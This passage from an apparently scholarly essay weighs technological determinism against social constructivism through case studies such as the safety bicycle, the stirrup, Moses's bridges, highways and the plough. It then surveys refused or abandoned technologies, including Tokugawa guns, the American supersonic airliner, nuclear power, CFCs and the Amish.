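Dafoe answers that the intensity of competition varies and that researchers can measure it. Societies under greater pressure should then become more alike in the traits that help them compete than sheltered societies do. A researcher could rank states in 1850 by the strength of their neighbours and the number of recent invasions, and check whether the more threatened ones adopted conscription and railways sooner. This would test the theory without treating a practice's survival as proof of its value.

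Turchin and others have proposed cavalry as one such measure. UCLA Anderson Review quotes their argument that mounted warfare was invented only once, by stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea. The arrival of cavalry would then indicate how intense war had become, without depending on how complex a society already was. But the same passage says that empires such as China went to great lengths to obtain horses. A well-organised state could do this more easily than a weak one, so the date when a society adopted cavalry may partly reflect the complexity it is supposed to explain.

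The disappearance of states is a more direct measure. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), notes that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that such disappearances have been rare since 1945. She attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest. If Dafoe is right, military pressure on how countries organise themselves should have weakened since then, at least in countries that no longer fear invasion. But trade grew rapidly over the same period, so a researcher would have to measure economic pressure separately before concluding that a country had become freer to refuse a technology.

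## What case studies and measurements show about technology's effects on society

Dafoe's theory is about groups that compete for generations, whereas social constructivists usually study one machine over a few decades. They tend to find that people argue about what the machine is for, and that the result depends partly on who wins. Economists have instead tried to estimate how much a particular technology changed where people live or who goes out to work.

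### How cyclists settled on the safety bicycle

The best-known constructivist case comes from *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984). They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. In the early 1900s physicists believed in X-rays, which exist, and some also believed in N-rays, which do not. Under this rule, a sociologist has to explain the belief in X-rays by showing how physicists persuaded one another, not by saying that X-rays are real. Similarly, a historian studying why one bicycle succeeded has to ask who thought it was better and for what purpose, and can't just say it was the best.

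The first step is to find the relevant social groups, organised or not, whose members all attach the same meaning to the machine. In the early 1880s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its riders were "young men of means and nerve" who mostly rode it for sport. Respectable people expected women to ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on a Sunday. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

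Each group saw different problems in the Ordinary. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 14 feet for a 54-inch wheel. A bigger wheel was faster, but the rider sat high above it and could pitch over the handlebars. Some makers altered the high-wheeler to make it safer. Others used a chain to drive a low rear wheel. With twice as many teeth on the pedal sprocket as on the wheel sprocket, a 27-inch wheel also covers 14 feet per turn of the pedals. Pinch and Bijker pointed out that changing attitudes could also solve some problems. For example, women could ride more easily if people stopped objecting to them wearing trousers.

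Pinch and Bijker described the invention of the low "safety" bicycle as a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898, because they thought that treating it as the obvious next step left out the alternatives people took seriously at the time. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a low front wheel and a chain to the back one, but it failed commercially, while firms produced and sold some of the modified high-wheelers that now seem like oddities. By 1898, everyone took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

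Constructivists call the end of such a dispute "closure". It happens when the groups stop seeing a problem, even if nobody has solved it. An advertiser may convince buyers that a machine is already safe, or people may redefine the problem. According to the university course notes *The Social Construction*, the air tyre was a solution to the vibration of low-wheeled bicycles. Racing cyclists did not much mind vibration, and they laughed at the fat tyres until riders who used them began to win. Racers then saw the tyre as a way to go faster.

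The racers changed their minds partly for social reasons, but also because air tyres rolled faster on the tracks of the time. Chain drive also removed the mechanical reason for a huge front wheel. A determinist could reply that once makers had good chains and air tyres, a low bicycle was likely to win almost anywhere, and cyclists in many countries did end up with much the same machine. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, summarise the constructivist view as the claim that whatever design emerges, "it could have been different". Pinch and Bijker showed that several designs were competing in the 1880s, but this does not by itself show that a different one could have lasted.

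The recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back with feet forward, is better evidence for this further step. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure used one to break the record for the distance ridden in an hour. The international cycling federation responded in 1934 with a definition of a bicycle that excluded recumbents from its races and records, and the faster design lost its best publicity. But recumbents are awkward on hills and hard for drivers to see, so they might have remained rare without the ruling.

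Closure on a design can also be reversed. In the 1970s, riders in Marin County, California, rebuilt heavy old bicycles to race down mountain tracks, and manufacturers later copied them. Rosen (1993) argued in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that Pinch and Bijker had separated the development of a design too sharply from the wider society, and had said too little about the groups that were supposed to connect the two.

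### Farmers who ran washing machines from their cars

Users sometimes put a machine to uses its makers never planned. In a 1996 article, Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch described how rural Americans treated the car. In the early 1900s many farmers hated it, because city motorists frightened their horses and killed their chickens. Some blocked the roads or ploughed them up. A few years later, farm families were buying cheap cars such as the Ford Model T and using them as stationary engines. A farmer would jack up a back wheel, run a belt from it, and drive a washing machine, a corn sheller or a saw. Other firms sold kits to make this easier or to turn a car into a tractor.

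Using a car to run other machines made sense because few farms had another engine as useful. In 1920 about 31 per cent of American farms had a car, but only about 4 per cent had a tractor. The practice had largely disappeared by the early 1950s, because farmers could buy tractors, pickup trucks and small petrol engines instead. Electricity also spread, from about one farm in ten in 1935 to nearly all by the mid-1950s, and an electric motor ran a washing machine far more conveniently than a car did.

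Kline and Pinch's case shows that the car's design did not dictate how people used it. But farmers used it as an engine only while other engines were scarce, and they stopped without anyone persuading them that a car was only for transport. Their use of the car for travel lasted. As families drove to larger towns to shop, many village stores lost their customers, and people without a car had to travel further to shop. Farmers were therefore free to reinterpret the car as an engine, but they still became more dependent on it for transport.

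Groups can sometimes use the same technology for different purposes without competing. *On making infrastructure visible* (Pinch, 2010) describes a planning meeting in Ithaca, New York, where a rabbi asked for permission to set up an eruv, a symbolic boundary that lets Orthodox Jews carry belongings outside their homes on the Sabbath. Existing telephone and power lines could form most of the boundary while still serving their original purpose. But religious law required the poles to stand exactly beneath the wires, and many did not, so the community could give the poles this new meaning only if someone paid a contractor to add plastic columns.

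### The stirrup and feudalism

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American medieval historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup led to the rise of the feudal aristocracy. In his account, it reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century. With his feet braced, a rider could hold a lance firmly under his arm and strike with the weight of a charging horse behind it. The Frankish leader Charles Martel wanted an army that could fight this way, but horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so he seized church land and granted it to followers who promised to serve on horseback. White traced the feudal aristocracy to these grants.

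Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton, two English medievalists, replied in 1963 in a review called *Technical Determinism*. They accused White of "a chain of obscure and dubious deductions from scanty evidence". It was uncertain when the Franks got stirrups, and no good source showed Martel's men charging with lances under their arms. Later research has mostly supported the critics. Archaeologists have found stirrups in only a small share of Frankish warriors' graves from the period, and the charge White described seems to have become common only around 1100, which would have been much too late to explain Martel's land grants.

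White's causal claim would be doubtful even if his dates were right. Chinese riders had stirrups by the fourth century, but stirrups did not lead to Frankish-style feudalism in China. White knew of a similar difficulty in England, where he believed the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but still fought on foot. He wrote that "a new device merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". This is soft determinism, and much of the explanation then depends on Martel's decision.

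White's argument about the heavy plough has held up better than his argument about the stirrup. He argued that the plough let farmers in northern Europe cultivate rich clay soils that a lighter plough could not turn properly, which fed more people and larger towns. Hilton criticised the social consequences White drew from this. But in 2016 the economists Thomas Barnebeck Andersen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard tested the claim about towns by comparing regions that had more fertile clay soil with regions that had less, before and after the heavy plough spread around the year 1000. Towns grew faster in the clay regions afterwards, and they estimated that the plough could account for more than a tenth of the growth of towns in the high Middle Ages. They could test this because soils vary across hundreds of places, whereas White's account of the stirrup depends on one ruler's decisions.

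### The low bridges of Long Island

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner distinguished two ways a technology can be political. In the first, people design or arrange it to settle a dispute that a different design could have settled differently. In the second, the technology itself requires a particular form of authority, or at least fits one much better than others.

Winner's most famous example of the first kind is the road bridges of Robert Moses, who directed public works around New York from the 1920s. About two hundred bridges over the parkways on Long Island were unusually low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Winner relied on Moses's biographer, Robert Caro, who attributed the low bridges to Moses's prejudice against black and poor people. They usually travelled by bus, so the bridges would keep them away from the public park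 at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this story in 1999, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* He pointed out that regulations already barred buses and lorries from the parkways, regardless of the height of the bridges. Low bridges were also cheaper and common on roads meant for leisurely driving, and buses could reach the beach by other roads. In the same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper presented a timetable for buses to Jones Beach.

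In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges on Robert Moses's Southern State Parkway and on two parkways north of the city, the Hutchinson River and the Saw Mill River. The average clearance was 107.6 inches, or about nine feet, on the Southern State, compared with 121.6 and 123.2 inches, or about ten feet, on the other two. The difference supports Robert Caro's account that Moses meant to keep buses out, which Campanella thought was plausible. It is much weaker evidence that the lower bridges had that effect, because a twelve-foot bus would not fit under a ten-foot bridge either, and the regulations would have excluded it anyway.

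One of Moses's aides told Caro that a law can easily change but a bridge is hard to tear down. The bridges could therefore have kept buses off the parkways if the state had later allowed them there. Neither Caro nor his critics measured how many people the bridges kept from the beach, which would require knowing how many would have come by parkway and did not come by another route.

One of Winner's better examples is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick installed new moulding machines there, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled men could operate them, so he no longer needed the skilled moulders who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone. This is good evidence that people do not always adopt machines for their efficiency. But the machines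 had no lasting requirements, since McCormick stopped using them. His power over his workers explains the outcome.

Winner also discussed a case in which nobody seems to have meant any harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone. Large farms adopted the harvester so quickly partly because the United States ended a programme in 1964 that had brought Mexican workers to its farms, and growers who had relied on them had to find a substitute.

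### Do some machines require a chain of command?

The second kind of political technology is closer to the thesis that technical systems impose their own demands. Winner traced the argument to Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who wrote in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict authority even after a revolution. Even workers who owned their mill, he argued, would have to start work when the steam engine started.

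Winner thought the atom bomb was the clearest case of a technology that requires hierarchy, since it is so lethal that any state that keeps one needs a strict chain of command to control it. He was more cautious about most other technologies. He noted that Swedish car workers had assembled cars in teams and that workers managed factories in Yugoslavia, so large-scale production might not require the usual hierarchy. He also distinguished conditions inside a system from conditions in the society around it. Even if a railway needs its drivers to obey dispatchers, it does not follow that citizens must obey their government in the same way.

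Plutonium partly tests whether the controls needed within a technical system spread to the rest of society. In the 1970s many people expected nuclear plants to recycle plutonium as fuel. The legal scholar Russell Ayres, whom Winner quotes, warned that the danger of theft would create pressure for secret surveillance and weaker controls on the government. France has recycled plutonium commercially for decades and has used it in power reactors since 1987. Armed police guard the shipments and many details are secret, but France has kept its elections and independent courts. So plutonium seems to require strict security for its own handling, but not an authoritarian state. However, Ayres worried most about what would happen after a theft, and France has had no known theft large enough to test that.

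Other technologies may be compatible with a political arrangement without requiring it. Advocates of solar energy in Winner's time, for example, argued that it would encourage local democracy because households and towns could run their own panels. The panels made local control possible without making it likely. Many households and towns do run their own, but companies have also built solar farms that cover thousands of acres and send their power into the grid.

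### Highways and the decline of central cities

Case studies cannot easily show how large an effect a technology had, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Between 1950 and 1990 the population of American metropolitan areas grew by 72 per cent, while the population of their central cities fell by 17 per cent. New highways let people work downtown and live further out. But officials may have built more highways where people were already leaving the city, which would make the highways partly a result of suburbanisation.

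The economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow addressed this problem in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007). In 1947 federal planners drew up a national highway network to connect distant cities and serve defence. A city where several of the planned routes met usually got more highways through its centre, whether or not its residents wanted to commute from the suburbs. Baum-Snow used the number of planned routes to predict how many highways each city got, and related the predicted number to the change in the city's population. Economists call the planned routes an instrument, and the method works only if the routes affected population solely through the highways.

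Baum-Snow estimated that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18 per cent. He calculated that without the interstate network, the total population of central cities would have grown by about 8 per cent by 1990 instead of falling by 17 per cent.

This is a very large effect for one technology, but the estimate can be disputed because many planned routes met at old railway and industrial cities, which might have lost people for other reasons. Baum-Snow allowed for several differences between cities, but not all. Other causes also contributed. The economist Leah Boustan estimated in 2010 that for each black migrant who arrived in a northern or western city after the war, about 2.7 white residents left.

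Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving on interstate highways in American cities rises roughly in proportion to the highways' total lane length. This matches the town in the opening example, where wider streets brought more cars. But the cycle continues only if officials respond to the extra traffic by building more roads, and they may decide to charge drivers or run trains instead.

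Highways have moved people out of city centres in both China and America, but by different amounts. Baum-Snow and colleagues (2017) estimated that each highway out of the centre of a Chinese city moved about 4 per cent of the central population to the surrounding area after 1990. The estimate for America is 18 per cent, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ in length. A determinist would expect the effect to have the same direction in both countries, but its size probably depended on housing, incomes and who could afford a car.

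None of these studies supports the claim that highways developed independently of human choices. Congress agreed in 1956 to pay 90 per cent of the cost of the interstates, and without that decision many cities would have built far fewer highways. Baum-Snow's method even depends on planners having chosen the routes for their own reasons.

### The plough and women's work

Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn looked for effects over a much longer period in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), which tested an idea of the Danish economist Ester Boserup. Men and women could share farm work fairly easily when they used a hoe or digging stick. Controlling a plough and the animals that pull it takes more upper-body strength, and ploughing is hard to do while looking after small children. Boserup suggested that men therefore did more of the farming in plough societies, women worked more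 at home, and people came to regard this as natural.

The three economists took records of traditional farming from a database of more than 1,200 ethnic groups. They matched these groups to the languages people speak today, to estimate what share of each country's population had ancestors who used the plough. In 2000, women's labour force participation was roughly 12 to 16 percentage points lower, depending on the estimate, in countries where everyone had such ancestors than in countries where nobody did. People with plough ancestry were also more likely to agree that men should have first claim on a job when jobs are scarce.

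But societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and his co-authors used climate and soil to separate the plough's effect from earlier attitudes. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from the plough than sorghum and millet do, because farmers must prepare large areas in a short time. Land suited to the first three crops predicted ploughing, and the link with unequal gender roles remained. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who had grown up under the same laws and in the same labour market, people whose parents came from plough societies still held less equal views on average. This suggests that parents passed on attitudes long after the family had stopped farming.

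Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard (2015) found that societies with a longer history of farming had less equal gender roles, so some of the plough's apparent effect may be due to farming in general. The economist Morgan Kelly has warned that results from studies of this type can look more certain than they are, because neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways and so cannot be counted as independent cases.

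If the estimate is roughly right, the plough shaped society without developing autonomously. Farmers used it where it suited their land and crops. The effect was also an average, and people could overcome it. Farmers in Sweden and Denmark have used ploughs for many centuries, yet both countries now have some of the highest rates of women in paid work in the world, helped by public childcare and separate taxation of husbands and wives.

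### Why close studies and long histories disagree

The historian Thomas Misa noticed in 1988 that authors who study long periods and large areas tend to find technological determinism, while those who study particular workshops, firms or towns usually do not. The bicycle shows why. The workshops of 1885 had many designs, each with supporters who had their own reasons for favoring it. Over a century and several continents, the main fact is that millions of people came to use cheap two-wheeled machines with pedals and a chain.

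The scale of a study can mislead its author about whether the outcome could have been different. A close study records every argument and rejected design, which makes the outcome look open even if most of the arguments had little chance of changing it. Outcomes look inevitable in a long history because it leaves out the people who decided, even if a few of their decisions mattered a great deal. Misa also thought that writers of large-scale histories often assume that organisations adapt rationally to new machines, when they should demonstrate it.

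Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* that both findings can be right. If one workshop rejects a profitable machine, a competitor may adopt it, in which case the choice matters locally but barely changes the industry's total use of the machine. Where competition is weak, individual choices can have lasting effects, as they did on the power systems of Hughes's three cities.

But scale alone does not explain the difference. A close study can show people who had very little choice, such as a Meiji minister in 1870 who feared invasion. And the plough study covers thousands of years, yet in it different tools led to different societies rather than one common path. What people stood to lose by refusing a technology, and whether someone else would have adopted it anyway, are better guides to how much choice they had than the scale of a study.

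Specialists who have expressed a judgement of technological determinism have mostly been critical. Dafoe searched for the term "technological determinism" in three leading journals in the history and sociology of technology, and took the 20 highest-ranked results from each. Of these 60 works, 25 expressed a judgement of determinism, and 19 of those (76 per cent) were critical. The count is good evidence of opinion in the field but very little evidence that the critics are right. All three journals publish many close studies, so if Misa's observation is correct, contributors would tend to reject determinism even if it held over longer periods.

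### Whom constructivists leave out

Winner complained that if social forces explain everything about a machine, "technical things do not matter at all". His 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* argued that constructivists study how people settled on a design but show little interest in how it then affected people's lives. It also argued that by following the groups that took part in a dispute, constructivists miss those who had no chance to take part.

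The air tyre illustrates both charges. Pinch and Bijker's account ends when cyclists agree on its value. But demand for tyres created a rubber boom in the 1890s, and in the Congo Free State, which belonged personally to King Leopold II of Belgium, agents forced villagers to collect rubber. They took hostages and killed people who did not deliver enough. The villagers had no say in the design of bicycles, so a search for the groups that argued about tyres would miss them. The tyre's success gave Leopold's agents a strong reason to use forced labour, but did not make it necessary, since growers later produced rubber on plantations.

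Pinch replied in a 2010 article that the constructivist approach does not claim that technologies have no effects. He and Bijker saw no need to stress that a bicycle depends on roads, a stiff frame and a tight chain, he wrote, because this was obvious. His reply answers the charge that they denied physical effects, but not the complaint about the villagers. A method that leaves out consequences will miss some of the most important ones, even if its users know that they exist.

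Constructivists can correct part of the problem by looking harder for the people a technology affected. Pinch and Bijker included women who could not respectably ride the Ordinary, and Norton's history of the street covers pedestrians as fully as motorists. But a researcher has to decide to look for such people, and needs some idea of the technology's consequences to know where to look. Studies like Baum-Snow's can help because they measure effects on a whole population, including people who left no record of what they thought.

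### Determinism as an excuse

Sally Wyatt, a sociologist of technology, argued in 2008 that scholars should not merely dismiss determinism, because other people keep using it. She distinguished four uses:

| Wyatt's term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justificatory | People cite technology to defend a decision | A manager says new software makes redundancies unavoidable |
| Descriptive | An author claims that technology develops independently and causes social change | Barnett and his co-authors on the order of inventions |
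| Methodological | A researcher begins with the available technology to see what it explains | Heilbroner's question about what the steam-mill required |
| Normative | Technology has escaped political accountability, so people no longer decide on it democratically | A utility expands without any public decision about how much power is needed |

Evidence against one use may not affect the others. A historian can refute a descriptive claim by showing that people designed the software for their own purposes, but the manager may still win approval for the redundancies. The manager's statement can also be partly true. If competitors have already cut their costs with the same software, the firm may have to respond, though it could retrain its staff or reduce their hours instead.

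Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, suggests how belief in technological determinism could help to make itself true. If voters and officials think that technology follows its own course, they will expect governments only to help people adapt to it. They then leave the decisions to companies and experts, and technology really is outside everyone else's control. For example, drawing on the historian Shane Hamilton, he argues that talk of "agribusiness" in the mid-twentieth century made large industrial farms seem inevitable in America, and that this helped to shift policy towards subsidies for them. Claims that nobody can slow down AI could become self-fulfilling in the same way.

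Dotson calls the language of agribusiness only one factor in the shift, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the interests behind it. Large farms and food companies would have lobbied for subsidies whatever word they used, and officials may have adopted the language because they already favoured the policy. To show that believing the outcome was inevitable made a difference, a researcher would need cases in which similar interests were at stake but fewer people held that belief.

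## Technologies that were refused, slowed or abandoned

Refusals test technological determinism, much as finding a similar firm that kept its staff and survived tests a manager's claim that new software makes redundancies unavoidable. If people always build what they can and keep what they have built, no society should give up a technology it could profit from. But a refusal is good evidence against determinism only if the technology was worth having, which is often hard to establish if people never built it or soon abandoned it.

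### Collecting the cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looks for "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

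One proposed form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost at $1–10 billion a year and the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion. Scientists and campaigners have opposed even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, although showing this would require experiments.

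Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected many more candidates. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a Soviet computer network. It also reports that governments considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has said that his full list has about 160 cases, many of which need further investigation.

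We can't estimate from either collection how often people refuse valuable technologies, because the researchers looked for refusals and chose them by hand. Some entries are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and soon ran down. He argues that surveys probably undercount refusals because unbuilt machines leave few records. That is likely, but the lack of records also makes it hard to know whether those machines would have worked.

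AI Impacts' own main doubt is whether the developers would have gained, since a company has no financial incentive to provide a social benefit it cannot charge for. Earlier Covid vaccines would have saved many lives, for example, but a manufacturer might not have earned much more by finishing two months sooner.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. By 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese then abandoned guns almost entirely for more than two centuries. According to *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's 1979 review of the book, Perrin's main explanation was that samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword and resented peasants who could learn to shoot quickly.

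The Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603, restricted gun-making. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post based largely on Perrin, says that in 1607 the government required gunsmiths to move to one town and get approval for every order. It also paid them when they had little work, which encouraged them to obey. For most of the eighteenth century, the government alternated between ordering 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next, an average of about 140 a year.

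But Japanese historians reject the claim that the country gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their evidence. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect crops from animals such as boars and deer. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 the villages had 586 guns. Villages controlled who could use them. One village refused to let a man keep his gun because he seemed selfish, and gave it to someone it trusted.

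Enomoto argues that people restrained their use of guns against one another. After a large uprising in 1637–38, in which both sides used firearms, lords and villagers rarely shot at each other. Villagers who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. Lords feared that shooting villagers would cost them their legitimacy, and the central government generally prohibited such shootings.

Japan also fell behind in gun design. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), notes that matchlocks remained Japan's dominant firearm for over three centuries while Western armies moved on to newer types. Historians disagree about why. The blog post quotes Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, who think the end of the wars made guns less useful, and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the government deliberately stopped manufacturing and innovation. Both causes could have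 contributed, but the government's controls were incomplete. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* says the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and then set up a hidden gun works.

Japan's restraint on military guns lasted about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853 and the government urgently needed modern weapons. Watt doubted that an episode in a peaceful, closed country could prove Perrin's claim that people can control technology, but the timing fits Dafoe's theory.

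### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop an airliner faster than Concorde, which Britain and France were planning. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs. Boeing won the design competition, and 26 airlines reserved 122 places in the delivery queue. Boeing, its engine supplier General Electric and thousands of workers in Seattle stood to gain.

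The main objection to Boeing's supersonic airliner was the sonic boom. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to test the public's reaction, producing 1,253 booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. The physicist William Shurcliff founded a national campaign against the boom in 1967, and economists attacked the government subsidy for the airliner. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion. Boeing had not finished a prototype and did not continue with its own money, so nobody had to enforce the decision. Two years later the aviation regulator banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

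Congress probably gave up little profit by cancelling the American supersonic airliner. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, and the British and French governments never recovered the development costs. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for only seven months. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that people can refuse a lucrative technology, but better evidence against the claim that governments finish whatever engineers can build, especially once a large contractor and a city depend on the project and a billion dollars is at stake.

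Bans on supersonic flight over land closed many potentially profitable routes, so Concorde's losses are not conclusive evidence of how an American supersonic airliner would have fared. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the American ban, and the start-up Boom is developing a new supersonic airliner.

### Nuclear power in the United States and Germany

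American utilities ordered about 250 power reactors and cancelled nearly half of them, although no national law forbade them to build. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts attributes the increase to stricter safety rules, some of which changed during construction, and is unsure whether campaigners intended this. But many utilities would have cancelled plants anyway because demand grew more slowly after 1973. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that construction delays, cost overruns, and problems with safety and waste disappointed earlier hopes of a nuclear revival.

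To estimate the benefit that Americans gave up, AI Impacts supposes that cheap nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Saving $20 on each megawatt-hour would come to $16 billion a year, and the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. However, the financial saving assumes that American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of their own, and a utility that cancelled a reactor in 1980 did not have that option.

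The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a clearer case of refusal because it had already been built. The utility spent about $6 billion on it, but local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. In 1989 the company agreed to close the plant, which had never sold power commercially. It sold Shoreham to New York State for one dollar, and customers paid much of the plant's cost through their bills.

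Germany closed reactors that were working and profitable. In 2010 it had 17, which supplied more than a fifth of its electricity, and Angela Merkel's government extended their operating lives. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 and large protests at home, the government closed eight and set closing dates for the others. The last three shut in April 2023. The law was easy to enforce because only four companies lost the right to run reactors, and none could run one in secret. The government later agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

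An economic study cited by AI Impacts estimated that shutting down about half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution, against a gain of $0.2 billion from avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. Opponents of nuclear power may put a much higher value on avoiding the risk of accidents. But if the estimates are even roughly right, Germany gave up something valuable, unlike an airline that did without Concorde.

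Some refusals of nuclear power are now ending. In 2025, Belgium repealed its plan to abandon it. C3 News Magazine reports that Constellation Energy intends to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's best-known nuclear accident, and sell all its electricity to Microsoft. That reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Germany has not reopened any of its reactors, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called closing them a mistake. In October 2025, a demolition crew blew up the cooling towers at the former Gundremmingen plant.

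Lock-in can also make a refusal hard to reverse. Once nuclear plants are gone and their staff have retired, a government that changes its mind must pay to replace them. AI Impacts adds that when countries build fewer reactors, engineers learn less about building them cheaply, so nuclear power stays expensive and utilities have less reason to return to it.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They are cheap, do not burn and are barely poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

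Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop production almost completely by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

A few chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter, had opposed regulation for years but promised in 1988 to stop production. CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. Users had more to lose. The industry estimated that Americans owned over $100 billion worth of equipment that relied on CFCs. But the Montreal Protocol only stopped new production, so people could keep most of that equipment until it wore out.

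Members of the agreement also stopped trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer members convert their factories. A country that refused to sign would therefore lose suppliers and customers instead of gaining an advantage over its rivals.

Some firms still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012. They could detect this without entering a factory because the atmosphere mixes gases from everywhere. Other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers had been using the gas because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities increased inspections, and global emissions fell sharply by 2019.

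### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, most of them in the United States, judge devices mainly by how they might affect the community. Each church district of about 20 to 40 families has its own, mostly unwritten, rules, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the Amish banned telephones from their homes around 1910 but later allowed several families to share one in a shed. They may ride in a neighbour's car but not own one, because they fear that owners would travel more and live further apart, an effect that Illich later described in Los Angeles.

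Neighbours can easily see a car in a yard or a power line to a house. The church may excommunicate a baptised adult who breaks an important rule and won't give way, and family and friends then limit their contact. People choose baptism as young adults, and more than four in five stay. This suggests that many accept the rules, although someone who leaves risks losing almost everyone they know.

Amish farmers and carpenters sell to outsiders, so they face economic competition. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how dairy companies began in the 1960s to demand that farmers chill milk in large tanks. The Lancaster bishops refused grid electricity and Sunday milk collections, but they relaxed their rules to allow tanks that ran on diesel engines and batteries, which let the farmers keep their market.

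The Amish refusal of some technologies also depends on people who use them. Neighbours drive the Amish to distant places, hospitals treat them, and the American armed forces defend them, though they will not fight. With that protection, they have grown in number since 1920, when there were about 5,000 of them, mainly because they have large families. A group that turns down productive machines can therefore outgrow groups that adopt them, at least if nobody attacks it.

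### What made refusal possible?

The mechanisms in earlier sections imply that a technology should be harder to refuse when people have invested heavily in it, lack a substitute, face strong rivals, cannot detect violators or must control many producers.

| Case | Investment already made | Substitute | Pressure from rivals | Detecting violators | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New military guns in Japan | Small industry | Older guns, swords | Weak until 1853 | Fairly hard: Sendai hid a works | Few towns |
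| American supersonic airliner | About $1 billion, none in service | Ordinary jets | Concorde, a weak competitor | Very easy | One main contractor |
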